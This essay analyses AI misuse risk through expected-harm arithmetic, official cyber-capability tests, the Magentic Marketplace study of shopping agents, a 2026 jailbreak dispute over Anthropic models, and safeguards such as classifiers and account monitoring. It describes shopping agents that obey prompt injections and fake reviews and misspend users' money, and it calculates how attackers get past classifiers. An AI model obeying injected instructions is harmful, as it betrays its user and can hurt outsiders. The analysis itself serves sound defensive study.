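expected harm = attempts × chance of success × average harm per success

Suppose people try to misuse a system 100 times. Half the attempts succeed and each success does 1 unit of harm, so the expected harm is 100 × 0.5 × 1 = 50 units. The developer releases a new version on which 5% of attempts succeed, a tenfold reduction similar to the one consistency training achieved in Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the new version is far more capable, so each success does 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 100 × 0.05 × 100 = 500 units, ten times as much. To keep it at 50, the developer would have had to cut the success rate to 0.5%.

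A more capable system can therefore be harder to steer but more dangerous when someone succeeds. Greater ability may help a model recognise a trick, and its developer has more reason to work on its refusals. But anyone who gets past those refusals can use the model's greater abilities to do harm, so a falling attack success rate isn't enough by itself to show that newer models are safer.

The number of attempts can also change. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it highly likely in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. An attacker who can retry freely needs about 2 attempts on average at a 50% success rate and about 20 at 5%. The lower rate delays him but doesn't reduce the harm he eventually does, unless more attempts become too expensive or the developer stops him first.

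The harm from each successful attack should include only what the attacker couldn't have done otherwise. If a free model would have given the attacker the same help, steering a better one adds no harm.

### What a successful attacker could now get

Official tests of hacking ability show how quickly the potential harm is growing. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the network, built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and left no deliberate weakness for the models to find. Two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed.

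| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's earlier test, an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI found that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Within eight months, two models could reliably break into a much better protected network.

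AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results don't reflect performance in public use, where the safeguards are on. The tests measured how much harm a steered model could do, but not how often an outsider would succeed in steering one. The network also had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so a well-run company would probably be harder to attack.

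Constantin reports that the results support OpenAI's view that both models reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets.

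The second route changes how much an attacker gains from one successful request. A model that only answers questions gives him information, but he still has to do the work. An agent that needs only a general goal could do that work itself after a single instruction. This also helps the developer somewhat, because a 15-hour attack leaves much more activity to notice than one written answer does.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any in the most difficult category. In the other three, Astra's success rates were 2 to 4.5 times Sol's, far short of the hundredfold rise in the invented example, but a success rate on a test isn't a measure of harm. When a model goes from never breaking into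 a protected network to doing so every time, the harm it could do there rises from almost nothing, so a ratio doesn't describe the change well.

The harm also depends on the target's defences. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC argues that progress in AI models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. A company that fixes its security weaknesses reduces the harm a steered system can do, even if the system itself doesn't change.

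### Agents that spend their users' money

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers and a collaborator, tested how easily outsiders can steer AI agents that shop for people. It simulated a market in which one set of agents bought for customers and another sold for businesses. Each customer wanted either Mexican food or a contractor's work, and asked for one to three items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating. The buying agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid.

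A purchase counted as satisfactory only if it met every requirement:

customer's gain = value of the order × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the business meets all the requirements and 0 if it misses any. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $20 on average, a customer whose agent pays $20 gains $40 − $20 = $20 if the restaurant is suitable and loses $20 if it isn't.

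Businesses could put manipulative text in their descriptions. The researchers compared honest descriptions with five kinds of manipulation:

- fake awards and certifications;
- invented reviews and claims of popularity;
- frightening claims about competitors;
- a basic prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the agent;
- a stronger prompt injection that used emergency language to steer the agent away from competitors.

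The researchers then measured how many of the three payments, on average, went to the manipulative business. Prompt injection often redirected all the payments made by GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B. Fake credentials and invented reviews also increased payments to that business, particularly from the last two models. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually averaged fewer than one such payment, though the stronger injection raised Gemini's average to 1.6 in the restaurant market. The manipulations had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5.

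This fits the idea that better models are harder to steer, but ability alone doesn't explain the pattern. The gpt-oss-20b agents made larger gains for restaurant customers than GPT-4o did, yet they were still easy to manipulate. The manipulations were also fixed in advance, so Sonnet 4.5 might prove less resistant to an attacker that kept searching, as consistency training did.

Every model also had a weakness that businesses could exploit without deception. The agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and almost never the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 always took the first. Bansal and colleagues estimate that being first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. This doesn't harm the customer if all the offers are equally good. But an agent that doesn't wait can't find out whether a later offer is better, so a business can win by answering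 quickly instead of lowering its price.

The model that best resisted manipulation was therefore among the easiest to steer by timing. When the researchers gave agents 100 search results instead of 3, customers' total gains fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning), but by only 4.3% with GPT-4o, which was easily manipulated. Resistance to one kind of influence doesn't reliably predict resistance to another, so a developer can't test a few irrelevant features and assume that a model will ignore the rest.

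### Harm to the user and harm to outsiders

In the marketplace, the agent's own user loses most directly, by paying too much or getting the wrong thing. Honest competitors also lose sales. Steering a purchase is closer to a money pump than a jailbreak is, because the agent is trying to help its user and a bad purchase defeats that aim. The user can also notice, complain and switch agents, which gives the developer a reason to fix the problem.

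A user who is the adversary, as in Zhang's customer-service cases, has no reason to complain, and the people he harms may not know that an AI system was involved.

The harm the same weakness can cause depends on what the agent is able to do. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in a restaurant's description wastes a customer's money if it can only order lunch. If it also has access to a company's network, whoever wrote the instructions might use the agent against people who never dealt with it. An experiment on purchases can therefore reveal a weakness without showing how serious it would be elsewhere.

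### When the US government acted on a jailbreak

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led to a dispute over how much harm a successful jailbreak could do. On 12 June, the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports. Anthropic had released the two models, its most advanced, three days earlier, according to Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that the order applied even to the company's own foreign employees, and that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

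The government didn't give specific details of its concern, according to *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. The public explanation comes largely from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome. The company believed the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It reviewed a demonstration that had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

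Anthropic objected mainly that the success did almost no additional harm. It contrasted a narrow jailbreak, which gets some restricted help in particular circumstances, with a universal one, which bypasses a model's safeguards very broadly. Both would count as successes in a test that recorded only whether an attack worked, but the universal one would be far more dangerous. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expected somebody eventually would.

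The government's caution has some merit, because one narrow success doesn't show how far the same method might extend. But Anthropic points out that hardly any model could stay on sale if every narrow jailbreak justified a withdrawal. The decision should depend mainly on what the jailbreak lets someone do that they couldn't do otherwise.

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after the Commerce Department reviewed the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic had added a new classifier to block attempts at exploitation (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). The classifier works outside the model and doesn't require any change in the model's preferences.

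### Safeguards outside the model

A classifier is a separate program that checks requests or replies and can block them. It is useful partly because it doesn't converse with the user. Flattery and an earlier concession may make the main model more willing to comply, but the classifier has made no concessions and its task isn't to please the user. It is also a trained system, however, and may respond to irrelevant wording.

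A developer can monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour over time and close one before its owner finds an attack that works. Monitoring can also reveal a harmful task that someone has split among several conversations. Anthropic required that customer data for Fable 5 be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. The company said this requirement hurt it with customers, and that many users found the model's safeguards too broad.

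The third safeguard is to restrict who can use the system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a November release of one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Because both forms use the same model, differences in misuse risk should come mainly from the safeguards and who has access.

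Restricted access also helps developers distinguish legitimate users from criminals. A security company testing a client's network may need the same help that a criminal wants, so a model that gave everyone the same answer would have to refuse the company or help the criminal. Anyone can claim to work in security, but passing an application process is harder to fake, so it gives the developer a much better reason to treat two people differently. This protection weakens if an approved user is dishonest or a criminal gets hold of an approved account.

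### How much the model's own coherence still matters

A comparison of two hypothetical models shows what coherence adds when other safeguards are in place. The first is the invented model that complied with five phrasings of a harmful request at different rates, up to 61%. The second is consistent and complies 2% of the time with every phrasing. In both cases, a classifier misses one in ten of the requests that the model would answer, and each failed attempt has a 50% chance of getting the account closed.

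| Safeguards and attempts | Inconsistent model, best phrasing | Consistent model |
|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 61% | 2% |
| Classifier, one attempt | 6.1% | 0.2% |
| Classifier and account closure, repeated attempts | 11.5% | 0.4% |

The last row gives the chance that an attacker succeeds before losing his account. This chance equals *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.5), where *p* is the chance of success on each attempt. If accounts were never closed, an attacker who kept trying would eventually succeed against either model.

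The classifier reduces the benefit of consistency from 59 percentage points to about 6, but an attempt to misuse the inconsistent model is still about 30 times as likely to succeed. If outsiders make 100 single attempts on each model and each success causes 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 610 units for the inconsistent model and 20 for the consistent one. The remaining benefit matters most when each success is very harmful.

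These figures assume that the classifier misses one request in ten whichever model it protects. If the wording that gets past the inconsistent model also gets past the classifier half the time, an attacker's chance on one attempt rises from 6.1% to about 30%. If strange wording makes the classifier more likely to block the request, the chance falls. A developer therefore has to test the model and its safeguards together, because misuse depends on how consistently the combination protects. A good classifier can compensate for an inconsistent model, but even a consistent model can lose some of its protective benefit if the classifier is inconsistent.

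Many attackers don't need to get past a well-protected model. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking software that criminals combine with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Resold access also makes account monitoring less effective, because the account may not identify the person using it.

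Someone who downloads an open model can run it without the developer's classifier or a provider monitoring the account. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing, so its original consistency offers little protection. For now, a criminal gains from steering a hosted model mainly when it can do something that open models can't. In 2025, AISI found that open models trailed the leading models in cyber capability by 6 to 10 months, and a later comparison found a narrower gap. AISI cautioned that open models might not match the more recent jumps as quickly, but if they do, the help that a hosted model refuses today could be available without steering within a year.
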